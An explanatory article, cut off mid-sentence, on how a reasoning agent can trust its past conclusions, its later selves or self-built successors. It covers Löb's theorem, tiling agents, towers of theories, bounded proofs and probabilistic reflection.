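# Trusting a future self or an external memory

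## What does it mean to trust one's own past or future conclusions?

In logic and the theory of knowledge, self-trust is a reasoner's reliance on conclusions it cannot check when it uses them. Almost all extended reasoning involves some of it. A mathematician cites a lemma she proved last year, and a traveller leaves many decisions about a journey to his future self. Philosophers treat such reliance as a question about rational belief, while logicians study what a formal system can prove about itself. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, have combined the two questions by asking what a reasoner would have to assume if it could inspect and rewrite its own workings.

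Suppose an agent establishes on Monday that a certain sorting program correctly sorts any list it receives. Call this claim φ. The argument is too long for the agent to remember, so it keeps only a line in a notebook, "φ holds". On Tuesday it must decide whether to install the program. It can see the line in the notebook, but the line's being there doesn't logically imply that the program is correct. To conclude φ, the agent needs a further premise, that if the notebook contains "φ holds" then φ. It must also get this premise without going through Monday's argument again, or the notebook has saved it no work.

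On Monday, before it begins the argument, the agent might also consider leaving the whole matter to its Tuesday self, which would find out whether the program is correct and then install it or not. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, compares this to planning a driving route to a new city without planning one's steps. The survey calls the general requirement Vingean reflection: an agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without being able to predict exactly what that self will do. Standard Bayesian decision theory is little help here because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent can work out what a later self it knows to be rational will do, and it doesn't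 need a notebook to keep its conclusions in.

Both agents are missing a link from "this source has concluded φ" to "φ". It makes no difference to the form of the link that one source lies in the past and the other in the future. To an agent embedded in the world, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, the future self is just another part of the environment, and the same goes for the notebook. What does differ is how much the agent knows about the conclusion. On Tuesday it has read the line and can make do with one conditional, about one sentence. On Monday it does not know what its later self will conclude, so it needs a conditional for every sentence that the later self might come to accept. (An agent deciding whether to start keeping a notebook at all is in the Monday position too.)

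### The soundness schema

Write S for the source. The *soundness schema* for S is the family of statements

> if S asserts φ, then φ,

one for each sentence φ. "Asserts" is shorthand, and its meaning depends on the source:

- For the agent's own proof system, it means that a proof of φ from the system's axioms exists. An instance of the schema can fail if an axiom is false or a rule leads from truths to a falsehood.
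- For a later self, it means that the later self accepts φ at some given time. An instance can fail if that self reasons badly, or reasons by different rules from the ones the agent has in mind.
- For a store, which is any record outside the agent's working memory, it means that the record contains φ when the agent reads it. An instance can fail if φ was false when the agent wrote it down, or if the record has changed since.

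Trusting a store therefore usually includes trusting the earlier self who wrote in it, as well as the paper or disk. The schema also leaves out part of what delegation requires, because it covers only trust in one's future reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant note that long-term planning requires trust in one's future goals as well. A later self could have only true beliefs and still do something the agent would hate.

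Trusting one claim from a source is a much smaller commitment than trusting all of them. An agent may remember that it checked Monday's argument three times. That gives it a reason to believe the notebook line recording the argument's conclusion, but little reason to believe the next line. To trust every line, it needs a reason to trust the notebook itself.

Some instances also require much more than others. If the agent has already proved φ, then "if S asserts φ, then φ" follows immediately, since a conditional with a true second half is true. If φ is false, say 0 = 1, the instance amounts to the claim that S does not assert 0 = 1, so anyone who accepts the full schema for a proof system has accepted that the system is consistent. The useful instances would be those where the agent wants the conditional before it knows whether φ is true.

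The agent has to take the instances in the family one at a time. It cannot replace them with the single sentence "everything S asserts is true", because a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for all the sentences of its own language (Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth).

### Proofs, and sentences about proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and a few rules of inference, all explicit enough for a machine to check each step. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers whose language has a symbol 0 and a symbol s for "the next number after", so that s0 is 1 and ss0 is 2. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + sy = s(x + y). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we use the second axiom to get s0 + s0 = s(s0 + 0), use the first to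 get s0 + 0 = s0, and substitute to get s0 + s0 = ss0.

Such a theory is about numbers, but it can also make statements about proofs, because sentences can be coded as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, for instance 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". A string of symbols is coded by raising successive primes to the symbols' numbers and multiplying the results, so the sentence 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a finite list of sentences and gets a number in the same way. Whether a given number codes a proof of the sentence numbered 90 can then be calculated, and arithmetic can describe such calculations.

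The provability predicate □φ is the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of the sentence that has φ's number". Whenever a theory of this strength proves φ, it also proves □φ, since checking a finished proof is a finite calculation. The soundness schema for the theory's own proofs, □φ → φ, goes in the other direction.

The *diagonal lemma* shows why the way back is hard. It states that for any property F of numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves "G if and only if G's number has property F". The construction uses templates, which are sentences with a blank for a number. One template is "filling the blank of template number __ with that same number produces a sentence whose number has property F". If this template is number k, filling its blank with k produces G. G is then about the sentence produced by filling the blank of template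 k with k, which is G itself. If F is the property of being even, G is a harmless sentence equivalent to "my number is even".

If F is instead "is not the number of a provable sentence", the lemma supplies a sentence Q that is equivalent to ¬□Q, "Q has no proof". Suppose the theory also proves the trust instance □Q → Q. Then, in the theory, assuming □Q gives Q, which is equivalent to ¬□Q and contradicts the assumption, so the theory proves ¬□Q. Since ¬□Q is equivalent to Q, the theory also proves Q, and hence □Q, which makes it inconsistent. So a consistent theory cannot prove this instance. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem likewise rules out the instance for 0 = 1, since no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result to every instance except those where the theory already proves φ.

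### Credence and the worth of a note

People who rely on notebooks seldom claim certainty, and probability can express a weaker belief. A *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent assigns to a sentence. The sentence may be purely mathematical. For example, an agent that has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π might give credence 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, even though the digit is not random.

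The conditional probability of B given A is P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Suppose that, before opening the notebook, the agent gives 0.2 to the notebook containing the line "φ holds" and 0.19 to it containing the line and φ being true. Its credence in φ given the line is then 0.19 / 0.2 = 0.95. Its credence in the conditional "if the notebook contains φ, then φ" is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, because the conditional fails only when the line is there and φ is false. The difference is much larger for a notebook that has only a 0.01 chance of containing φ and would certainly be wrong if it did. The plain conditional still gets 0.99, because the notebook probably contains no such line, but the credence in φ given the line is 0. A probabilistic form of the soundness schema should therefore use the conditional probability. The ratio is undefined when P(A) = 0, which matters for reasoners who are sure of their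 own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain not to take some action gets 0/0 when it asks what would follow from taking it.

Whether 0.95 is enough trust for the Tuesday agent to act on the note depends on the possible gains and losses. The agent can compare its options by their *expectations*, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose installing the program gains 10 units if φ is true and loses 40 if it is false. Acting on the note then has an expectation of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. If redoing the proof always gives the right answer but lowers the outcome by 3 units, its expectation is 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5, so the agent should use the note. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 40, acting on the note would have an expectation of only 4.5, and the agent should redo the proof.

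A figure like 0.95 can come from a track record. In Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), a person is *calibrated* when their average confidence in their opinions matches the proportion of those opinions that are true. Someone who is right about only 60% of the things they are 80% confident in is not calibrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an approach on which people should treat themselves as measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends a rule for revising one's credence in a claim given evidence, which may itself be uncertain, about one's reliability with claims of that kind. It applies the rule to a thinker who may be short of oxygen. All this presupposes that the thinker can reason soundly about the record, which is what an agent is questioning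 when it asks whether to trust its reasoning at all.

### Why not guess?

*Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent in a fixed world that it can describe completely in mathematics. The agent makes decisions with the help of a deduction engine, a device that proves mathematical statements. The post asks why the agent should not save energy by replacing the engine with a pseudo-random device that labels statements true or false.

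One commenter thought the answer was obvious. The agent can deduce that the switch would make its future decisions random, and random decisions almost never give the best result, so it will keep the engine without having to prove that the engine is trustworthy. The post's author replied with an example involving two boxes. The engine deduces that opening box B means death and opening box A yields a nickel, so the agent opens A. But suppose the agent first had to decide whether to use the engine for such choices or save energy by guessing. Calling the engine useful means that if it ranks box A above box B, then box A really is better, which is an instance of the soundness schema for the agent's own engine. The commenter was not persuaded. Why can the agent simply deduce consequences when choosing between boxes, but must first establish that the engine is useful when choosing between deducing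 and guessing?

The exchange stopped there, but the question has an answer. If the agent keeps the engine, it will open whichever box the engine ranks higher. To count that as good before the engine has run, the agent must already treat the engine's ranking as connected to the facts about the boxes. It could avoid this by evaluating the boxes itself in advance, but then it would spend the energy it was hoping to save. The commenter is right about any choice small enough to settle beforehand, but the agent doesn't need self-trust for those choices.

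Another commenter observed that the engine can at least prove that the random device makes false statements, but cannot prove that the engine itself does. This puts the engine ahead on reliability but, as the author answered, does not show that its lead is worth the energy.

If the agent does not believe that its beliefs reflect reality, it has no reason to think for longer, copy itself or improve its methods, since more thinking by an unreliable thinker may do more harm than good. But if it believes without reservation that its beliefs reflect reality, it has trouble with sentences like Q.

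Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the rewrite is an improvement. Suppose it comes across a new version of itself that differs only in checking proofs faster, and so can consider more rewrites in the time available. The new version will act on proofs that the old one has never seen. Any human engineer would argue that the change is an improvement because whatever those proofs establish is true. The machine can't use that argument, though it may find another justification. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the same difficulty in agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, and calls it the Löbian obstacle.

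Wei Dai proposed that the agent might judge its actions on the assumption that its own reasoning is consistent. A reply in the thread *AI reflection problem* explains that such an agent could copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that allowed the copying, because it cannot prove that an action that is good if its reasoning is consistent is also good without that assumption.

People disagree about how much any of this matters. In a review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, an unnamed reviewer doubted that the obstacle is important. The reviewer did accept that there is a real gap in the understanding of how to apply mathematical proof to such systems, and that future reasoners might share some of the difficulties of proof.

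People seem to live with the dilemma by being confident of many things they cannot prove and staying ready to change their minds. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* tries to let an agent do the same. Its first attempt requires exact self-calibration, which means that for every statement A, credence p and time T, the agent's credence in A, given that it gives A credence p at T, is p. At p = 1, the agent is certain of "if I am certain of A, then A". This is the soundness schema again, and the author expected Löb's theorem to apply. The second attempt lets the conditional credence lie anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01, so an agent that knows it is certain of A need only give A a credence of 0.99.

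The first version of *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* required the conditional credence to lie between 0.99p and p. That range shrinks to nothing as p approaches 0, so the agent had to be almost exactly right about improbable things. After a commenter pointed this out, the author changed the requirement to trust within 0.01. Somebody then objected that the new band is too wide when p is small, since an agent that gives every lottery ticket a half per cent chance of winning will buy them all. The reply was that the band only limits the error and does not require one. That is correct, but the objection has some merit, because trust to within 0.01 cannot by itself distinguish a risk of one in two hundred from a risk of one in ten million.

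The author left two questions open: whether the band leads to contradictory beliefs, and whether it is strong enough to make the agent keep its engine running and work on improving it. The author added that these questions might be premature while nobody had a good account of probabilistic reasoning about mathematics. An answer to a version of the first question came out of a workshop to which Paul Christiano had brought the idea of consistent probabilistic reflection. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the participants spent the following week proving that one formulation after another would not work, and had a promising one a day after the workshop was due to end.

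## How far can an agent that works by proof trust its own proofs?

Suppose an agent accepts only what it can prove. To rely on old proofs without repeating them, or on proofs that its later self will find, it needs the soundness schema □φ → φ for its own theory T. If T is consistent, it cannot prove the instances for Q and for 0 = 1. Martin Löb generalized this in 1955 by proving that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The agent can therefore prove instances of the schema only for sentences it can prove without them, where it doesn't need them.

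### Löb's theorem

The proof needs the diagonal lemma and three facts about provability, which logicians call the *derivability conditions*:

- *Necessitation*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- *Distribution*: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- *Introspection*: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Distribution holds because anyone with a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join the two and add ψ as the last line, and T can prove that this always works. Introspection is necessitation proved inside T. All three conditions hold for Peano arithmetic and for any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can recognise.

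Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ for some particular φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by distribution again.
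5. □L → □□L, by introspection.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □L, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption is first used at line 7. Before that, T has proved only that if L is provable, then φ is provable. With the assumption, T proves that if L is provable, then φ holds. L is equivalent to this conditional, so T proves L, and φ follows.

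Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. The assumption □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is then equivalent to T being consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, line 10 would be 0 = 1.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. For such a sentence H, T proves H ↔ □H. This includes □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, which makes H true.

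The ten lines don't depend on □ meaning provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads it as "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that" and finds that the same proof causes problems for the standard logics of knowledge and belief. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has the soundness schema for knowledge as an axiom, so whatever an agent knows is true. S5 also has necessitation and distribution, and introspection follows from its other axioms. If the language contains a sentence like L for each φ, the agent therefore knows every φ, including the false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, replaces the truth axiom with a ban on believing contradictions, but with the same sentences in the language, its agent still believes a contradiction.

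Logicians normally avoid this by working in languages that can't express L. Ahrenbach objects that people have no difficulty with sentences like "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge ("φ, and everybody knows this sentence"). The common knowledge example is weaker than it looks, because that definition mentions itself only as something people know, while L mentions itself in the if-clause of a conditional, and a language can allow the first kind of self-reference without the second. But an agent that does arithmetic and attributes knowledge to coded sentences gets L from the diagonal lemma, even if its designer didn't intend it. At least one axiom therefore has to be given up, and Ahrenbach proposes two weaker sets of axioms.

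### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent for which all this has practical consequences. The agent has a *fallback policy* f, which assigns a default action f(o) to every observation o. The default might be to do nothing. It also has a *suggester*, a clever program that the agent does not fully trust. When the agent observes o, the suggester may propose another action a, together with a formal proof in T that

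> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1, is the expected utility of doing a after observing o. The agent checks the proof and does a if the proof is valid, or f(o) if it isn't. It never has to calculate an expected utility, because the proof can work from the definition. T might be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

A designer can easily see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. The agent takes either the fallback action or one that T proves is no worse, and the designer believes what T proves.

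The action a may include a rewrite of the agent, so that it follows a new policy at its next observation. Suppose the new policy has the same design, with a theory T′, a new suggester and a new fallback policy f′. The old suggester now needs a proof that making this successor is at least as good as f(o). The natural proof copies the designer's reasoning:

1. The expected utility of a is the average of what the successor will obtain after each possible observation, weighted by probability. (One term in the average covers the possibility that the successor does not get to observe and act at all.)
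2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least EU(o, f(o)).
3. After any observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
4. So after any observation, the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action.
5. So a is at least as good as f(o).

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the world. The agent can prove step 3 in T by inspecting the successor's code. Only step 4 needs the soundness schema, because it goes from "T′ proves that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". It needs the schema for every pair of an observation and an action, because the agent does not know what its successor will see or what the new suggester will propose.

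Suppose the successor will make one of two equally likely observations. Its fallback action is worth 0.6 after either one, and the old fallback action is worth 0.5, so the successor looks like a safe improvement. If its suggester finds an action worth 0.8 after one of the observations, the average rises to 0.7. But if T′ proved a false inequality, the successor might take an action worth 0. Unless T can rule that out, the argument stops at step 3 and the agent turns down the rewrite.

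Suppose T′ is the same theory as T. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove the instances required in step 4 only if it could already prove that every action, after every observation, is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, which would make the cautious default the worst policy.

The agent can get stuck here even if it decides to leave its code alone. Fallenstein and Soares treat that decision as a choice of successor, because the agent will still be there a moment later, acting on proofs it has not yet seen.

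Schmidhuber's Gödel machine keeps its current program unless it can prove that a rewrite would do better. The earlier difficulty about trusting the new version applies here too, and the machine also cannot put an upper limit on how well the old version would do. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept a proof of anything, and the suggester might happen to offer it the best action available. The theory cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than making no change.

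Nobody expects a real agent to run entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it suits reasoning about source code when an agent wants very high confidence. In the exchange that Open Philanthropy published, researchers gave the more mundane reason that so much theory and machinery for handling logical sentences already exists. The assumptions about the world can at least be met. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended the argument to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, and showed that graphs with a certain structure meet simplified versions of the conditions.

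### Counting down

Step 4 requires T to prove the soundness of T′, but T′ can be a different theory from T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the simplest way to use this freedom in their 2013 paper. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every instance of the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the schema for T₁, and so on. If ZFC is sound, the axioms added to make T₁ are all true, so T₁ is also sound, and so is every level above it. If we assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists (an infinite size so large that ZFC can't prove it exists), we can also prove that every level is consistent.

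An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves the soundness of T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and cannot use this argument to approve another successor. Staying the same also counts as a rewrite in this model, so the agent uses up the seven rewrites even if it makes no other changes to itself.

The designer could start at level one million instead, or put a theory T_ω above all the numbered ones by collecting all their axioms. An agent that uses T_ω can look at the work ahead before it picks a level for its first successor, but that level must be finite, and each later successor must use a lower one. Adding more levels above T_ω still leaves the chain of successors finite. Logicians index such levels by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and every descending sequence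 of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

The agent also loses some theorems with each rewrite. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not. I think the strongest objection to the tower, though, is that the eighth rewrite may be just as good as the seventh, for the same reason, and a human engineer would approve both.

### Counting up without end

Three short notes from a December 2013 workshop deal with a design that has no bottom level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had defined PA+0 as Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for PA+1, PA+1 as Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for PA+2, and so on forever. The definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits it.

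An agent could move along this sequence indefinitely, but Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in it are consistent but unsound, so they prove some falsehoods. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then the theories have only *nonstandard models*, meaning that their axioms fit only structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory may prove that a job gets done at some time when the only such "time" comes after every ordinary one, so an agent that relies on the proof can put off the job forever.

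In Fallenstein's own sequence, which came out of work with Christiano, all the theories are sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent. That is enough for a large class of claims, those of the form "for all times t, ψ(t)", where a calculation can settle ψ(t) for any given t. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, ψ(t) is the claim that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t.

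To see why consistency is enough here, suppose that Tₙ₊₁ proves a false claim of the form "for all t, ψ(t)". Then the claim fails at some time, say t = 412. A finite calculation shows that ψ(412) is false, so Tₙ₊₁ proves that too, and is inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in Tₙ. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it proves that the claim is true whenever Tₙ₊₁ proves it. The agent can therefore pass from T₀ to T₁ to T₂ and so on without end.

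Comparisons of expected utility do not look like claims of this kind, but Fallenstein and Soares put them into the right form. Let the agent's utility be a sum of rewards between 0 and 1, one for each time, with weights that have a finite total. Then a is at least as good as the fallback action exactly when, for every two times s and s′,

> weighted rewards from a up to s + all the weight left after s ≥ weighted rewards from the fallback up to s′.

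On the left side, a earns the highest possible reward at every time after s, and on the right side, the fallback earns nothing after s′. If a is worse than the fallback, these allowances eventually become too small to make up the difference. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a earns 0.5 each time and the fallback earns 0.6. After four steps the left side is 0.53125 and the right side is 0.5625, so the inequality fails. If a program can calculate the rewards and weights exactly as fractions, it can check every such inequality with finite arithmetic.

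The restriction excludes claims that something will eventually happen. A consistent theory can wrongly prove that the agent will finish a job at some time, because no calculation can refute that claim. "The agent will finish by time 1,000" is allowed, because a calculation can refute it if it is false. The agent can thus trust its successors' proofs about safety and deadlines, but not their proofs that something will happen at some unspecified time. It never runs out of theorems, but it still loses some with each rewrite, because Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot.

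### Keeping the proof instead of the conclusion

An agent that has already found a proof can simply recheck it. If the agent with the notebook had written down the whole of Monday's proof, it could check each step on Tuesday and so prove φ again, without needing a soundness schema. A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point. The theorem is an obstacle to trusting proofs before seeing them, but an agent can accept a proof in its own theory once it has the proof to check.

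An agent that is certain of a line reading "T proves φ" has □φ but not φ, so the line can't replace the proof. The line is still useful because, if it is true, a search through all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually find a proof of φ. But the line doesn't indicate how long the search will take.

If the agent keeps the proof, it only has to check it, not search for it again. This usually saves work, since many proofs are far harder to find than to check. It also limits the harm from a damaged notebook. If a smudge spoils a step, the check fails and the agent loses a proof, whereas a smudge in a conclusion stored without its proof could leave the agent with a false belief. But keeping proofs takes space, and checking them takes time at every use. A proof that cites a thousand lemmas depends on the proofs of those lemmas, so the agent has to keep them as well.

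None of this helps the agent on Monday if it wants to leave the proving to its later self, because there is no proof to keep yet. It could simulate the later self in full and check each proof, but then it would have done the later self's work already.

### Proofs of limited length

Real agents have limited memory and will never use a proof longer than some number of symbols, k. Let □ₖφ mean "T has a proof of φ with at most k symbols". For any particular k and φ, T does prove □ₖφ → φ. There are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, and for each one T can prove whether it is a proof of φ. If one of them is, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If none is, T proves that □ₖφ is false, and the conditional again follows.

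This kind of trust isn't much use, because it requires the search that the agent was meant to avoid. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100 to go through.

A quicker method uses a partial definition of truth. Tarski's theorem prevents T from defining truth for all its sentences at once, but T can define it for sentences of up to k symbols. T can then prove that a proof of at most k symbols never leads from true axioms to a false conclusion. In Peano arithmetic, the length of this argument grows as a power of k, not exponentially. Most of the argument is the same for every sentence within the limit, so an agent that expects to rely on many stored conclusions can work through that part once and reuse it.

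One might hope for a single short argument that covers every k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem that dashes this hope. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose T proves, in one go, that for all large enough k,

> if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

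Then T proves p(k) itself for all large enough k. The theorem requires f(k) to grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, with an allowance for the length added by turning a proof into a proof that the proof exists.

The logarithm comes from the length of numerals. The number one million takes only seven digits to write, so once T has a general proof about all k, the proof for k = 1,000,000 is barely longer. When k is large, the proof fits within the limit f(k), and the reasoning in the ten lines above still works when proof lengths are included. Löb's theorem therefore still constrains an agent with limited memory. The agent can trust bounded proofs, but where it can't already prove the statements in question, it can't get that trust from one short general argument.

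The same theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are identical programs, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other cooperates. By construction, if there is such a proof, both cooperate. The bounded version of the theorem then implies that such a proof exists when k is large enough, so both programs cooperate.

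### Moving to a stronger theory

A mathematician who accepts Peano arithmetic believes that its axioms are true and that its rules lead from truths to truths, so many people feel that she should also believe its theorems are true. Philosophers of mathematics use the name *implicit commitment thesis* for the view that accepting a theory commits a person to its soundness, even though the theory cannot prove it. On this view, she may add the soundness schema to her theory, then do the same for the new theory, and so on.

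The thesis is plausible for someone who accepts a theory because she thinks its axioms are true. It is less plausible for someone who uses set theory only because nobody has found a contradiction in it, and who has no view on whether sets exist. Even if we grant the thesis, we still need to ask whether it helps a machine.

An agent that uses T₀ and acts only on proofs will never approve a move to T₁ by the argument in steps 1 to 5, because T₀ cannot prove that T₁ is sound. The programmers would have to build in a rule that whenever the machine accepts a theory, it may also accept that theory's soundness schema. The machine then accepts T₁, T₂ and every level after that without further help. But a program produces everything the machine would ever assert under this rule, so all of it is the output of one fixed theory, here T_ω. To approve a successor with the same rule, the machine needs the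 soundness schema for T_ω, which by Löb's theorem it does not have. A cleverer rule would take the machine beyond T_ω, but the programmers have to write that rule down too, and its total output is again a single theory.

The mathematician is in a better position only if no fixed rule generates everything she would ever accept, or if she does not know which rule does. The second case is possible. Timothy Carlson proved William Reinhardt's conjecture that a truthful machine can consistently know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, provided that it does not know which one. A machine can instead know exactly which machine it is, but then it cannot know that it is truthful. An agent that rewrites itself is in this position, because it has its own source code and step 3 depends on reading it.

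### Is the obstacle real?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem rests on a mistake about what logic can do. A formal theory consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. Whether its theorems are true depends on what the symbols refer to, which the rules can't settle. A chess program whose rules omit castling will reach false conclusions about some positions, and we can see why without Löb's theorem. The post compares this limit to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument shows that our inferences about the world will work. Every agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes that the reasoning is sound. According to the post, this assumption is a belief *about* the agent's theory, T, and should stay outside it. An agent allowed such a belief can accept proofs in T from anyone, including a subordinate or a later self.

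A commenter replied that believing T is sound gives the agent a bigger theory, T plus that belief. The agent can now trust agents that use T alone, but not agents that share its belief about T, including its own later self. Adding "T is sound" to T is safe if T is sound, the commenter said, but it is easily confused with adding "T, together with this very belief, is sound", which leads to inconsistency.

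The post's author answered that the subordinate does not need any beliefs about soundness. Both agents may hold the extra belief, but they should accept only proofs in T. The commenter thought this left two unattractive options. If only the subordinate must accept only proofs in T, the agent has made itself a weaker successor, which recreates the tower. If the agent must also act only on proofs in T, it cannot decide to delegate, because T does not prove that delegating is a good idea.

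They also disagreed about what "trust" means. The author held that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one. The commenter took trust to mean a willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks, and kept asking for a description of an agent that would do this, but no one in the thread gave one. The commenter later said that insisting on one definition had been unproductive, and that the original paper claims only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle.

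The post is right that an agent can act on a proof without first proving that proofs are reliable. The suggester-verifier agent does so every time it accepts a suggestion. But that agent also decides by proof whether to create a successor, and a belief outside the theory cannot be a premise in that proof. Using the belief requires changing how the agent decides, and the post does not explain how to make that change.

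The author hints that the agent should hold its belief in soundness with less than certainty, test it against experience and revise it when it fails. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but adds that he did not show that such agents would keep their properties over time.

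## How does a small loss of precision make self-trust consistent?

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty on its own, because an agent that always knows its own credences exactly runs into a contradiction much like the one that Q causes in arithmetic. In a 2013 draft, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided this contradiction by letting the agent know its credences to within any positive error, however small, but not exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. The language still has no symbol for its own truths, but it can contain one for the credences of an agent that reasons in it.

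### Exact and approximate self-knowledge

The construction starts with a theory T, such as ZFC, and adds a symbol P to its language. P(φ) outside quotation marks is the agent's actual credence in φ. P inside quotation marks is only the symbol, so "P(φ) < 0.3" is a sentence that the agent can believe or doubt like any other.

The agent's credences must be *coherent*. We can picture this as spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T and letting P(φ) be the weight of the models in which φ is true. Contradictions then get credence 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Every theorem of T gets credence 1, so this agent is far more capable than the one with the notebook. It is uncertain only about sentences that T neither proves nor disproves, which include sentences about its own credences.

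Exact self-knowledge would mean that if P(φ) = r, then P("P(φ) = r") = 1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which T proves

> G ↔ "P(G) < 1".

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1", where P(G) is the probability the agent assigns to G, and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. If P(G) is below 1, the agent knows this and is certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent knows this and is certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0. Both cases are impossible, so no coherent agent has exact self-knowledge.

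The *probabilistic reflection principle* uses open intervals, which leave out their endpoints, in place of exact values. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all fractions a and b,

> if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent with credence 0.7 in φ is certain that its credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and even between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but the agent need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.7. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano said he was happy to accept this, since he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when he writes programs.

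G no longer causes a contradiction. P(G) still cannot be below 1, for the same reason as before, so it is 1. But the agent knows only that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on. Because it is certain of G, it is also certain that P(G) is below 1. It therefore believes that its credence falls short of 1 by an *infinitesimal*, an amount greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. This belief is false, because the credence is exactly 1. When a reader derived a similar false certainty, Christiano accepted it and replied that P can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal. The models that fit the agent's beliefs are therefore nonstandard, like those of the unsound theories that count up without end.

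The principle also has a converse:

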